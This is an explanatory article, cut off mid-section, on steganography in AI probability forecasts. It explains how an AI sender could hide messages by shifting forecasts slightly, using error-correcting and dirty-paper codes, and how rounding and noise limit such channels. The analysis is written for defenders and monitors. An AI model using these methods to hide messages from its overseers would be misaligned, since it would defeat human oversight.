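# Hidden messages in AI predictions: how much many harmless-looking numbers can carry, and whether added noise stops it

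## What it means to hide a message in predictions

A forecaster can hide a message in predictions by changing many of them slightly according to a code. Someone who knows the code can read the message, while everyone else sees ordinary forecasts. The subject draws on two older fields, the study of secret communication through channels built for another purpose and the mathematics of how much information a noisy signal can carry. AI makes it a practical concern because an AI system can issue huge numbers of forecasts, and because a system that outputs only numbers seems easier to trust than one that writes text or operates a computer.

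A service might issue 1,000,000 probability forecasts a day, such as a 63% chance that a parcel will arrive late or a 4% chance that a pump will fail within the week. The honest prediction is the number the service would report if it were only trying to be accurate. The AI behind the service could move any forecast by 1 percentage point, for example from 63% to 64%, and use a secret message to determine which forecasts it moves. Each such move is a hidden shift. Hardly anyone would plan a delivery differently because the forecast was 64% instead of 63%. In this example, the message is an instruction of 1,000 bits, or about 1,000 letters of English, which is enough for detailed directions. The question is whether forecasts that are each harmless can together carry that instruction and, if so, whether adding random noise to them prevents it.

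The AI system that hides the message is the sender. The receiver, which reads it, may be a person, another program, or another copy of the same model. A monitor looks for hidden messages, and a defender alters or limits the outputs to stop them, for instance by rounding the forecasts or adding noise. The company that runs the service may well do both jobs, but a defender can act without finding a message. During the Second World War, a US censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

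### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fair coin toss yields 1 bit. Picking one of 8 equally likely options takes 3 bits, because each question can halve the options, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

Entropy extends the measure to outcomes that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to describe an outcome as efficiently as possible, given by H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all of them. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. Most tosses land heads, as expected, so a long record of them can be stored in less than half as many binary digits as tosses.

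Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose the sender wants to convey X, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Let Y be the receiver's reading of a forecast. If the reading is right 90% of the time, whichever value the sender chose, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the forecast has conveyed 0.53 bits. If it is right half the time, the forecast has conveyed nothing.

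Capacity is the most bits per output that a sender can reliably get through a channel, whatever code the two sides use. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that it equals the largest mutual information the channel allows, which is 0.53 bits per forecast in the case above. Even a receiver who misreads one forecast in ten can recover the whole message almost without error if the sender spreads it over enough forecasts and stays below 0.53 bits for each.

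In the running example, an instruction of 1,000 bits is spread over 1,000,000 forecasts, so each forecast needs to carry only 0.001 bits on average. By the same formula, a receiver gets slightly more than that by reading each 0 or 1 correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a shift of 1 percentage point allows that accuracy depends mostly on how well the receiver can guess the honest prediction.

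### Why 1,000 letters hold about 1,000 bits

Each character of English text would carry about 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, but it carries much less because English is predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured this predictability by having a person guess each letter of a text in turn until the guess was right. When the previous 100 letters were known, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. Shannon used the counts of first, second and later guesses to calculate that the entropy lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and he settled on about one. The samples came from a single book, a biography of Jefferson, and he warned of considerable sampling error. On these bounds, a text of 1,000 letters holds between 600 and 1,300 bits.

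Researchers now use language models for the same guessing game, and the calculation is more direct because the models give a probability for every possible continuation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models over text from the internet and found that with 100 characters of context the results fell within Shannon's bounds. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives an average of 2.56 nats per token. A nat is 1.44 bits and a token is a chunk of 3 to 4 characters, so this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

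Shannon's estimate does not settle how much context it takes before the entropy per letter stops falling. His figures seemed to level off at around 100 letters, but Scheibner and colleagues saw the estimate keep falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, found no levelling off in books or scientific documents over contexts that doubled twelve times. A passage deep inside a long document therefore takes fewer bits per letter to encode than a short note that stands alone. Lufkin and colleagues quote Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.0 bits, though the upper bound in his own table is 1.3. For a note of 1,000 letters, one bit per letter is still a reasonable rough estimate.

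It is also plenty for an instruction. If the sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on a list of 1,024 instructions, the sender needs 10 bits to pick one.

### Covert channels and the prisoners' problem

Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1970s, when people began to run other people's programs on shared machines. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program and wants to be sure the program cannot pass it to the program's owner. Blocking access to files and messages is not enough because the owner has to receive a bill, for example, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a few bits or tens of bits could get out even with strict rules on the form of the bill.

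In Lampson's most subtle case, a program leaks information without any output by varying how much it computes and how much it reads from the disk. A second program on the same machine detects the changes in speed. The effect is faint and other activity obscures it, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get the information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although the rate may be very low. Much of the worry about forecasts rests on this observation.

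Lampson called such paths covert channels and defined them as "those not intended for information transfer at all". A forecast is intended to transfer information, so it belongs with the bill among what he called legitimate channels, which are outputs that somebody is supposed to receive and that have room for extra information. His remedy for those was masking, which means that the customer determines what goes into the channel. If a vendor publishes its prices, for example, the customer can work out the bill independently. Masking does not work for a forecasting service, because a customer who could work out the honest prediction would not need the service. The remaining option is the less strict one Lampson offered to customers willing to accept some leakage, which is to bound the channel's capacity.

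Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, came to a similar problem through arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces it to a plan that the United States considered in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. It needed messages with digital signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge. Simmons realised that the signatures could carry hidden information. About 10 bits would have been enough to do damage, because they can single out one silo among 1,000.

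He presented the general case as a story about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden agrees to pass messages between them on the condition that he can read everything. The prisoners accept, so they need a way to hide their secret conversation in messages the warden can read.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest way to hide a message like this. Suppose that every message has two valid encrypted versions, and that both decrypt to the same text with the warden's key. The warden decrypts the version he receives, finds the text he expected, and concludes that nothing is hidden. The receiver learns one extra bit by checking which version arrived. In the signature schemes Simmons then analysed, the hidden channel could carry as much as the open one. He called it a subliminal channel because the warden cannot detect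 it even though it is in plain view.

The hidden bit lies in the choice between two outputs that the warden finds equally acceptable, such as forecasts of 63% and 64% to someone who sees only one forecast. Simmons's two versions are both perfectly valid, and detecting a hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. The parallel weakens over many forecasts because a shifted forecast is slightly wrong, and if the service shifts enough of them, comparing the forecasts with what happened may reveal the shifts.

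### The receiver needs the code

In Simmons's schemes, the sender gives the receiver a secret number in advance. Without it, the receiver can read the hidden message no better than the warden can. Similarly, a reader of forecasts who does not know what each shift stands for sees only a million slightly imprecise numbers. Two separate parties therefore need a chance to agree on a code beforehand, and a defender who can rule that out has done much to stop the message.

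Two copies of one AI model may not need to meet beforehand to agree on a code. In Shannon's guessing experiment, a person guessed a text letter by letter, and the record showed a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each wrong one. Shannon noticed that an "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could restore the full text from this record. No person has such a twin, but two copies of a model come close because they share their weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Given the same input, both assign the same probabilities. If each copy were asked to choose a code, they might settle on the same one without communicating. A copy with the same input data can also recompute the honest prediction and see any hidden shift directly.

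This is only a possibility. The copies may have different inputs, and being able to arrive at the same code does not give either of them a reason to use it. A company defending against hidden messages also usually has an advantage over Simmons's warden, who never had the prisoners' secret key. It has the weights of the model it runs and can run another copy, but it still has to work out which code the weights would lead to.

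### Messages, disclosures and inherited traits

The messages discussed so far are deliberately coded, which requires a sender, a receiver and a code. Honestly reported numbers can also reveal a secret. Suppose a firm with 10 employees reports average pay of $50,000, then hires an eleventh person and reports an average of $51,000. Anyone can calculate from these figures that the new employee earns $61,000, even though nobody encoded that information. A forecasting service that relies on private records can disclose them in a similar way. Making the system more honest doesn't prevent this, because more accurate answers tend to disclose more.

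In subliminal learning, one model acquires a trait of another, such as a preference, by training on outputs that have no visible connection with the trait. The name resembles Simmons's term, but the transfer doesn't have to be intended, and nobody decodes a message. Training on the outputs transmits the trait, so a person who only reads them is not affected.

The distinction matters for choosing a defence. Keeping the code from the receiver stops a coded message but doesn't protect the newcomer's salary. A rule against training new models on the outputs prevents subliminal learning, but the receiver can still read a coded message.

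### AI forecasters in 2026

A few years ago the question mattered little in practice, because AI forecasts were clearly worse than those of good human forecasters, but that has changed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of 10 professional forecasters with a team of the 10 best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. In the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an AI took first place for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that AI models likely now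 match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy.

Forecasts this good are worth collecting in large quantities, and some researchers propose AI systems that output only numbers, which they see as a safe form of advanced AI. But a monitor can no longer count on finding a clearly better human forecaster to check the AI's numbers against.

No one yet knows, in general, how much information an AI system can hide in its outputs. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), invites researchers to find theoretical limits on this amount, mainly for natural language and for the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Limits should be easier to find for forecasts than for prose, because each forecast is a single number with a narrow range of plausible values and can eventually be compared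 with what happened.

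## How much a single prediction can hide

A forecast can hide information only in the part that readers cannot check. If a service reported a 6% chance of a late parcel when it should have reported 63%, its customers would soon notice. Hardly anyone can tell whether 63% should have been 64%, and nobody can tell whether 63.41827% should have been 63.41828%. How much a forecast can hide therefore depends on how many digits the service reports and how many of them are meaningful.

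### The ceiling set by the digits

A probability in whole percents takes one of 101 values, from 0 to 100, so one forecast can carry at most log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits, even if the sender picks the value without regard to the truth. Each further decimal place multiplies the number of values by about ten, which adds about log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public benchmark for AI forecasters that stores every probability as a whole number from 0 to 10,000, which raises the limit to 13.3 bits.

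Computers commonly hold a number to about 16 decimal places, and a carelessly designed service might output all of them. If only the first two are meaningful, the other 14 could carry 46.5 bits per forecast without affecting anyone's decision, so 22 forecasts could carry the 1,000-bit instruction in the running example. Human bidders have also used trailing digits to signal to each other. A defender can easily prevent this by cutting off the digits that nobody uses.

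The service in the running example prints forecasts as whole percentages, and the sender either moves a forecast by 1 point or leaves it alone. These two options let each forecast carry at most 1 bit, and it carries a full bit only if the receiver knows the honest prediction exactly.

Language models leave most of the percentage scale unused, which limits how much a sender can hide in numbers that look normal. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer test questions and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions. The entropy of the stated numbers ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits. A sender that has to keep to the usual mix of values can convey at most that much per number, because an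 output cannot carry more information than its entropy.

The restriction depends on how the service gets the number out of the model. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares two methods using the same model, Qwen3-32B, and the same questions. When the model simply wrote down its confidence, it used at most 12 different values in any test set. The second method averages over the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible digit, and it produced between 630 and 2,227 different values. This raises the most a single prediction can hide from 3.6 bits to at least 9.3.

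### What a shift costs in accuracy

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. The Brier score is strictly proper, so a hidden shift always worsens the expected score of a forecaster whose beliefs are right.

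Suppose that an event has probability q and the service reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and if the service reports p = q + d, this becomes d² + q(1 − q).

Even a perfect forecaster's score includes the second term, because the event is uncertain. A shift of d adds exactly d². A shift of 1 percentage point adds 0.01² = 0.0001, while a shift of 10 points adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. So the incentive to be honest is weakest for the smallest shifts, which are the ones a sender would want to use.

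No real forecaster knows q. The average loss in score is still d² if the honest predictions are calibrated, so that events given a 63% chance happen 63% of the time, but it can be lower if they are not. If a model's forecasts in some range are 4 points too high, moving one of them down by 1 point improves the expected score by 0.0007. Errors of this size are common. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model to forecast news events with five different scoring rules, and the resulting models had average calibration errors between 4 and 10 points.

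A Brier score difference of 0.0001 is small compared with other differences in the same experiments. The trained models scored about 0.165 to 0.173 on 965 questions. When Turtel and colleagues trained the model on the Brier score three times, changing only the random seed, the scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. Taking the median of five answers instead of one improved their main Brier-trained model's score from 0.1655 to 0.1610. Both differences are more than 40 times the 0.0001 increase from a 1-point shift.

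Given enough outcomes, a monitor with two sets of forecasts for the same events, one honest and one shifted, can still tell which is which by comparing their scores event by event. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove that when two forecasts lie d apart, the difference between their scores has variance 4q(1 − q)d². At even odds this equals d², so the standard deviation is d. Over n independent events, the average difference is d² and its standard error is d/√n. When n = 9/d², the average is three standard errors from zero, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 740 comparisons.

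| Hidden shift | Added Brier penalty | Shifted forecasts needed near even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.000001 | 9,000,000 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 90,000 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,600 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 900 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a looser standard for ranking forecasters: an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% level. By that standard, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 62,000 forecasts. Fewer forecasts are also needed when the outcome is more predictable. For pumps with a 4% chance of failure, about 14,000 are enough to meet the three-standard-error test.

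A service that issues 1,000,000 forecasts a day produces 90,000 in a little over two hours, so collecting that many is not very hard, but the honest forecasts are harder to get. A monitor who had them, and knew which they were, could find every shift by subtracting them from the issued forecasts, without waiting for any outcomes.

The choice of scoring rule matters most near 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, reporting 51% instead of a true 50% worsens the expected score by 0.0002, but reporting 2% instead of a true 1% worsens it by 0.0031, about 16 times as much. A defender who uses this rule therefore leaves the sender less room to hide messages in predictions of rare events. But honest forecasters also have reasons to move such numbers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*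 (2025) shows that if a constant share of outcomes is recorded wrongly, pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle can earn a better logarithmic score than reporting the true ones.

### How many digits carry real information

Weather and climate centres pay to store their data, so they have a practical reason to ask which digits are meaningful. Klöwer, Razinger and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing atmospheric data into its real information content*, studied output from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, which forecasts air quality around the world. They wrote each value in binary and compared every digit with the digit in the same position at the neighbouring grid point. They counted the mutual information between the two digits as real information, and treated digits that were not statistically related to their neighbours as false information. Most variables held fewer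 than 7 bits of real information per 32-bit value.

For water vapour, the first 7 of the 23 digits that set a number's precision held 99% of the real information, and the next nine held the remaining 1%. A sender could write almost anything in the last 16 digits of each value, and an encrypted message would look like the noise that normally fills them. The compression method that Klöwer and colleagues recommend would erase the message, because it rounds those digits to zero. It also saves money by making the files 39 times smaller than the standard 64-bit format, compared with 7 times smaller when all the real information is kept.

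The right number of digits varies with the quantity. Carbon dioxide concentrations stay within a narrow range worldwide, so their early digits hardly change and most of the real information is in the 2nd to 12th digits. A defender who wanted one rule for every forecast would have the same difficulty with failure probabilities for reliable pumps, which might all be below 1%.

Comparing neighbours works for air, but forecasts about separate parcels and pumps have no neighbours to compare. We can instead round those forecasts and see whether they become less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) did this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Rounding to seven equal steps worsened the Brier score by 1.9% on average, three steps by 11.8% and two steps by 31.4%.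 For superforecasters, the average losses were 40%, 236% and 562%. These losses look so large partly because the researchers averaged the percentage losses question by question. A superforecaster's Brier score on an easy question is already close to zero, so even a small increase is a large percentage. The median loss for superforecasters at seven steps was 10%.

Friedman and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of steps at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. That number averaged 6.1 per question across all forecasters, and 11.3 for an individual superforecaster. A choice among 11.3 steps carries at most 3.5 bits, about half the 6.66 bits that whole percents allow. The remaining 3 bits or so are precision that even an excellent human forecaster could not be shown to use.

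That doesn't prove the digits carry no information. The researchers chose a conservative test, and they note that people who had made more forecasts had finer thresholds partly because smaller losses can be detected with more data. Under the d² rule, a few hundred questions are too few to detect the value of a single percentage point, even if it has some. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post, proposes a similar test for any forecasting record, which adds larger and larger disturbances to the forecasts until the score becomes significantly worse. On a short record, such a test would make a service's forecasts look coarser than they are.

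A more direct check on an AI forecaster is to ask it the same question again. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five runs of a GPT-5.4 forecasting system on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecasts for a question had an average standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, which the paper describes as highly stable. By the d² rule, this variation adds at least 0.0017 to the Brier score, 17 times as much as the hidden shift adds. A monitor who reruns the model and gets 64% instead of 63% therefore can't tell whether the first forecast was shifted to carry a message.

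The noise also makes it harder for the receiver to detect a shift. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the receiver knows the centre of the curve but not the particular run, the receiver can tell a shifted forecast from an unshifted one about 55% of the time. This is barely better than guessing, but above the 52% that the running example requires.

Some models leave little room for hidden messages but forecast poorly. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models to forecast whether cancer trials would be completed. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, which leaves little room for an unnoticed 1-point shift. It also scored worse than forecasting the base rate for every trial.

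### Rounding as a defence

Rounding completely removes messages hidden in digits that nobody needs. Printing only whole percents removes everything beyond the second decimal, whatever code the sender used. This reduces accuracy very little on average. If forecasts are spread evenly, rounding to steps of width w adds w²/12 to the expected Brier score, which is 0.000008 for whole percents, 0.0002 for steps of 5 points, and 0.0008 for steps of 10.

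Rounding affects some users more than these averages suggest. Rounding a pump's 0.4% chance of failure to 0% adds only 0.000016 to the Brier score, but the owner of 1,000 such pumps would then expect no failures instead of four. A defender can reduce this error by rounding the odds on a logarithmic scale, which keeps more digits near 0% and 100%. Coarse numbers also cause problems for anyone who acts only on predictions above a certain threshold. In one comparison in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7% of the cases when the model mostly repeated a few values, and 28.1% when it gave finer ones.

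Asking the model for a coarser number may work better than rounding a fine one. Dai and Wang found that, for every model they tested, confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The coarser scale also reduces the most a single prediction can hide from 6.66 to 4.39 bits. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, so it is an open question whether forecasts of future events would improve in the same way.

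Rounding is much less effective against a shift in the digits that remain, because a small shift can push a value across a rounding boundary. Suppose the defender rounds every forecast to the nearest 5 points after the sender has acted. An honest forecast of 61% becomes 60%, and so does one shifted to 62%, so that shift disappears. But an honest forecast of 62% becomes 60%, while one shifted to 63% becomes 65%, so rounding turns a 1-point difference into a 5-point difference.

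If honest predictions are spread evenly over the whole percents, rounding to the nearest 5 points leaves only one upward shift in five that changes the rounded forecast. A receiver who knows the honest predictions can tell which forecasts a shift would change and ignore the rest, so the most that a forecast can convey falls from 1 bit to an average of 0.2 bits. The sender's average loss of accuracy stays at 0.0001, because each shift that still changes the forecast reduces accuracy five times as much. Rounding to the nearest 10 points halves what the sender can convey again, to about 0.1 bits, but quadruples the defender's own loss of accuracy.

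The defender could even report only "likely" or "unlikely", the two-step scale that made the tournament forecasts 31% worse. About one forecast in a hundred would then be close enough to 50% for a 1-point shift to change the reported word. That still leaves 0.01 bits per forecast, ten times what the running example needs, if the receiver knows the honest predictions. A receiver who has to guess them would get much less, because a forecast pushed up to 65% looks the same as an honest forecast of 65%.

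## How small shifts add up across many predictions

Rounding removes unneeded digits, but the sender can still use the ones that remain. A defender can disturb those by adding random noise to every forecast before publishing it. Suppose the sender moves a forecast from 63% to 64% and the noise then lowers it to 59%. The receiver learns very little from that one forecast, but it still learns a little from each on average, and this adds up over a million forecasts a day.

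### Shannon's formula for a noisy channel

Shannon calculated the capacity of a channel whose noise follows a bell curve, also called Gaussian noise:

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per output.

P is the mean squared shift, and N is the variance of the noise (its standard deviation squared). More noise makes C smaller, but C reaches zero only if the sender makes no shifts. Lampson similarly wrote that a faint effect can still leak information, only slowly.

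In the running example each shift is 1 percentage point, so P = 1. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, N = 25 and P/N = 0.04, and each forecast can carry ½ log₂ 1.04 = 0.028 bits. The 1,000-bit instruction then needs about 35,000 forecasts, which the service issues in less than an hour. (These figures ignore the limits at 0% and 100%, beyond which neither a shift nor noise can push a forecast.)

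A receiver that only noted whether each forecast was above or below the honest prediction would guess the direction of the shift correctly 58% of the time and get 0.018 bits of information per forecast. The rest of the information comes from how far the forecast is from the honest prediction. A forecast 9 points above it makes an upward shift twice as likely as a downward one, while a forecast 1 point above it barely changes the odds.

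The figure of 0.028 bits also assumes that the sender moves every forecast by 1 point, either up or down. If it moves some forecasts up and leaves the others unchanged, its two options are 1 point apart instead of 2. The capacity drops to about a quarter, or 0.007 bits, and the instruction takes about 139,000 forecasts, which is still only a little over three hours of output.

### Why the total keeps growing

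Suppose the sender conveys a single yes or no by moving 400 forecasts one point each, up for yes or down for no. The shifts add up to 400 points. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 points on each forecast, but it goes both ways and largely cancels out, so its sum has a standard deviation of only 5 × √400 = 100 points. The receiver adds up the differences from the honest predictions and gets the wrong answer about once in 30,000 tries. Sending all 1,000 bits of the instruction this way would take 400,000 forecasts, and the message would arrive intact 97% of the time.

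Repeating each bit works, but it uses more forecasts than necessary because it protects each bit separately. An error-correcting code protects the whole message at once. Each possible message has its own long pattern of upward and downward shifts, and the receiver looks for the pattern that best fits the forecasts. Two patterns picked at random differ in about half their positions, so over 40,000 forecasts a wrong pattern differs from the right one in about 20,000 places. Noise would cause an error only if it made a wrong pattern fit better across all those places combined.

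As patterns span more forecasts, the evidence for the right one grows in proportion to the number of forecasts, while the noise in that evidence grows only with the square root of that number. The chance that any particular wrong pattern fits better therefore shrinks exponentially, so the number of patterns in use can grow exponentially without causing confusion. Because each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of forecasts.

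Codes need long messages to get close to capacity. For a 1,000-bit message that may fail one time in 1,000, the usual approximation gives about 42,000 forecasts, instead of the 35,000 needed at capacity. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a computer security paper, notes that a user needs error control coding to signal reliably through a noisy covert channel.

### The receiver does not need the honest predictions

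So far we have assumed that the receiver knows the honest predictions, but it usually doesn't. If honest predictions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their standard deviation is about 29 points, much more than the defender's 5 points of noise. A receiver that treated this variation as additional noise would get 0.00084 bits per prediction, so it would need about 1.2 million predictions to receive the instruction.

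In 1983 the information theorist Max Costa proved that a sender who knows the honest predictions can avoid this loss entirely by using a suitable code. The capacity is still ½ log₂(1 + P/N), however widely the honest predictions vary, where N counts only the noise that the sender does not know. TU Berlin's *Writing on Dirty Paper (Costa's Theorem)* introduces this as the most surprising theorem in multiuser information theory. Costa compared the problem to writing on dirty paper when the writer can see the dirt but the reader cannot tell it from ink.

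Subtracting the honest prediction, so that only the message remains, would break the limit on the size of the signal, as TU Berlin's *Dirty-Paper Coding and Lattice Precoding* explains. In the running example, the sender would have to move a forecast by as much as 63 points to remove an honest 63%, which would make the forecast worthless. Costa's sender works around the honest predictions instead. Each message has many patterns, spread out so that one of them is always close enough to the honest predictions to reach with small shifts. The receiver works out which message the pattern stands for but never learns the honest predictions.

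The theorem applies only if the sender knows all the honest predictions in a block before it issues the first one. A service that calculates a day's forecasts overnight meets this condition, but one that answers requests as they arrive does not, and its sender will generally convey less. The theorem also limits the average squared shift, not each shift. In Costa's code, about a third of the shifts would be larger than 1 point, and about 1 in 400 would be larger than 3. A sender that could never exceed 1 point might convey less. Costa's proof assumed that the known part follows a bell curve, but later proofs removed that assumption.

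Most importantly for a defender, noise that the sender can predict gives no protection, because the sender can account for it when choosing the shift, just as it does for the honest prediction. This applies to a model's own variation between runs, such as the 4.1 points in the test on Polymarket questions, if the run's result is available to the model before it chooses the shift. The defender has to add the noise after the model has finished and draw it from a source the model cannot predict.

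### How much noise it takes

The same formula gives the noise a defender needs to keep the total below a chosen number of bits. To limit a day's million forecasts to 1,000 bits, each forecast can carry only 0.001 bits, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 27 points.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Bits per forecast | Forecasts needed for 1,000 bits | Most bits in a day | Added Brier penalty |
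|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 | 2,000 | 500,000 | 0.0001 |
| 5 points | 0.028 | 35,000 | 28,000 | 0.0025 |
| 10 points | 0.0072 | 139,000 | 7,200 | 0.01 |
| 27 points | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.07 |

Noise of 27 points would ruin the service because it would raise the Brier scores of the models that Turtel and colleagues trained from about 0.17 to 0.24. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. Noise of 5 points reduces accuracy much less, but the predictions could still carry 28,000 hidden bits a day, or nearly 5,000 words of English.

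When the noise is much larger than the shifts, the formula simplifies to a total of about 0.72 × n × P/N bits over n forecasts. P is also the Brier penalty from the shifts, and N is the penalty from the noise, so a defender who wants to halve the message has to double the accuracy it loses to noise.

To keep the total the same as n grows, N must grow in proportion to n, so the standard deviation must grow with the square root of n. Four million forecasts would need 54 points of noise. A year's 365 million forecasts would need more than 500 points, which makes no sense on a scale from 0 to 100. The same growth applies to differential privacy, in which the amount of noise is set to meet a formal guarantee. A monitor who tests the outputs can help the defender, because the sender then has to make its shifts smaller as the forecasts accumulate.

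### The output of one weather model

A million forecasts a day is a modest number for an AI system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI model four times a day to forecast weather worldwide, and it introduced the current version on 12 May 2026. The model card, ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), lists 119 quantities forecast for each point on the globe, including temperature, wind and humidity at up to 14 heights, as well as rain, cloud and waves. Each run covers 15 days in 60 steps of 6 hours and produces 51 versions of the forecast to show how uncertain the weather is.

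According to the implementation notes from ECMWF (2026), users receive the results on a 0.25-degree grid. This grid has 1,440 × 721 points, or about 1.04 million. One version of the forecast therefore contains 119 × 60 × 1.04 million = 7.4 billion values, and all 51 versions contain 378 billion. A single run produces as many numbers as the service in the running example would issue in about a thousand years.

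The count is somewhat high, because the model itself works on a coarser grid with about half as many points, and wave forecasts don't apply on land or soil forecasts at sea. Few users would download everything, but even a tenth of one run would be 38 billion values.

If a sender could shift every value by a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise, as in the running example with 5 points of noise, one full run could carry about 10.7 billion bits, or 1.3 gigabytes. To limit the run to 1,000 bits, a defender would need noise about 16,500 times as large as the shifts. For temperatures shifted by a hundredth of a degree, that means noise of 165 degrees. AIFS serves here only as an example of the volume of predictions. It is unusually easy to check because ECMWF publishes the model's weights and anyone can run it, which customers of a private forecasting service could not normally do.

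### The bandwidth limits of the 1980s and 1990s

Computer security faced the same trade-off decades earlier. Millen (1987) describes a view that information has leaked if one user can deduce something about another user's inputs from the outputs they observe. By that standard almost every shared computer leaks, so in practice people had to decide how fast a leak could be before it needed fixing.

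The US Department of Defense gave guidance on acceptable speeds for covert channels in its 1983 criteria for computers that handle classified data. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to apply the criteria. Developers can ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits per second. They should eliminate faster ones where possible, slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less, and make sure the system can record the use of any that remain above 0.1 bits per second. A rate above 100 bits per second seemed unacceptable for a secure system because many computer terminals ran at about that speed.

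These limits would not stop the instruction in the running example. A rate of 0.1 bits per second is 8,640 bits a day. With 5 points of noise, the forecasting service could leak up to 0.33 bits per second, which the criteria would allow as long as somebody could audit it. A sender could pass on one instruction a day at only 0.012 bits per second, and the criteria would not require developers to do anything about it.

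Gligor acknowledged that the limits did not follow from any specific policy, and that the right limit depends on what there is to steal. In one example, a system holds 10,000 satellite images and a channel leaks 10,000 bits per second. An hour of leaking gives away less than 0.2% of the images, so he considered the threat negligible. In another example, a system uses 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for about 8 hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. A hidden instruction is more like a key than an image archive, because it is short and useful as soon as it is complete. A defender should therefore limit the total number of bits leaked over the period that matters, rather than the rate.

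The guide also tells evaluators to calculate a channel's rate as if it had no noise, because other programs on the machine could slow the channel by up to about 75%, but only while they were running. The same caution makes sense for forecasts, where a defender can count only the noise it adds itself. When a sender can use several channels in parallel, the guide adds up their rates, so a company that sells ten forecasting products would have to count all ten.

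Noise worked best when nobody needed the exact value. Many operating systems numbered running programs in order, and a program could leak 10 to 500 bits per second by affecting which number came next. Assigning the numbers at random, Gligor's remedy, reduced the leak to almost nothing with hardly any loss of performance. People use a forecast for its value, so a defender cannot randomise it as freely.

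### Fuzzy time

The best-known attempt to stop a covert channel with noise involved clocks. In a computer with several processors, a program could send a 1 by flooding the shared connection to the memory with requests for a millisecond, or a 0 by sending none. A second program read the message by timing its own memory requests. This channel leaked more than 1,000 bits per second. The concern was a program with a hidden purpose, since a disloyal user could more easily pass on information in person.

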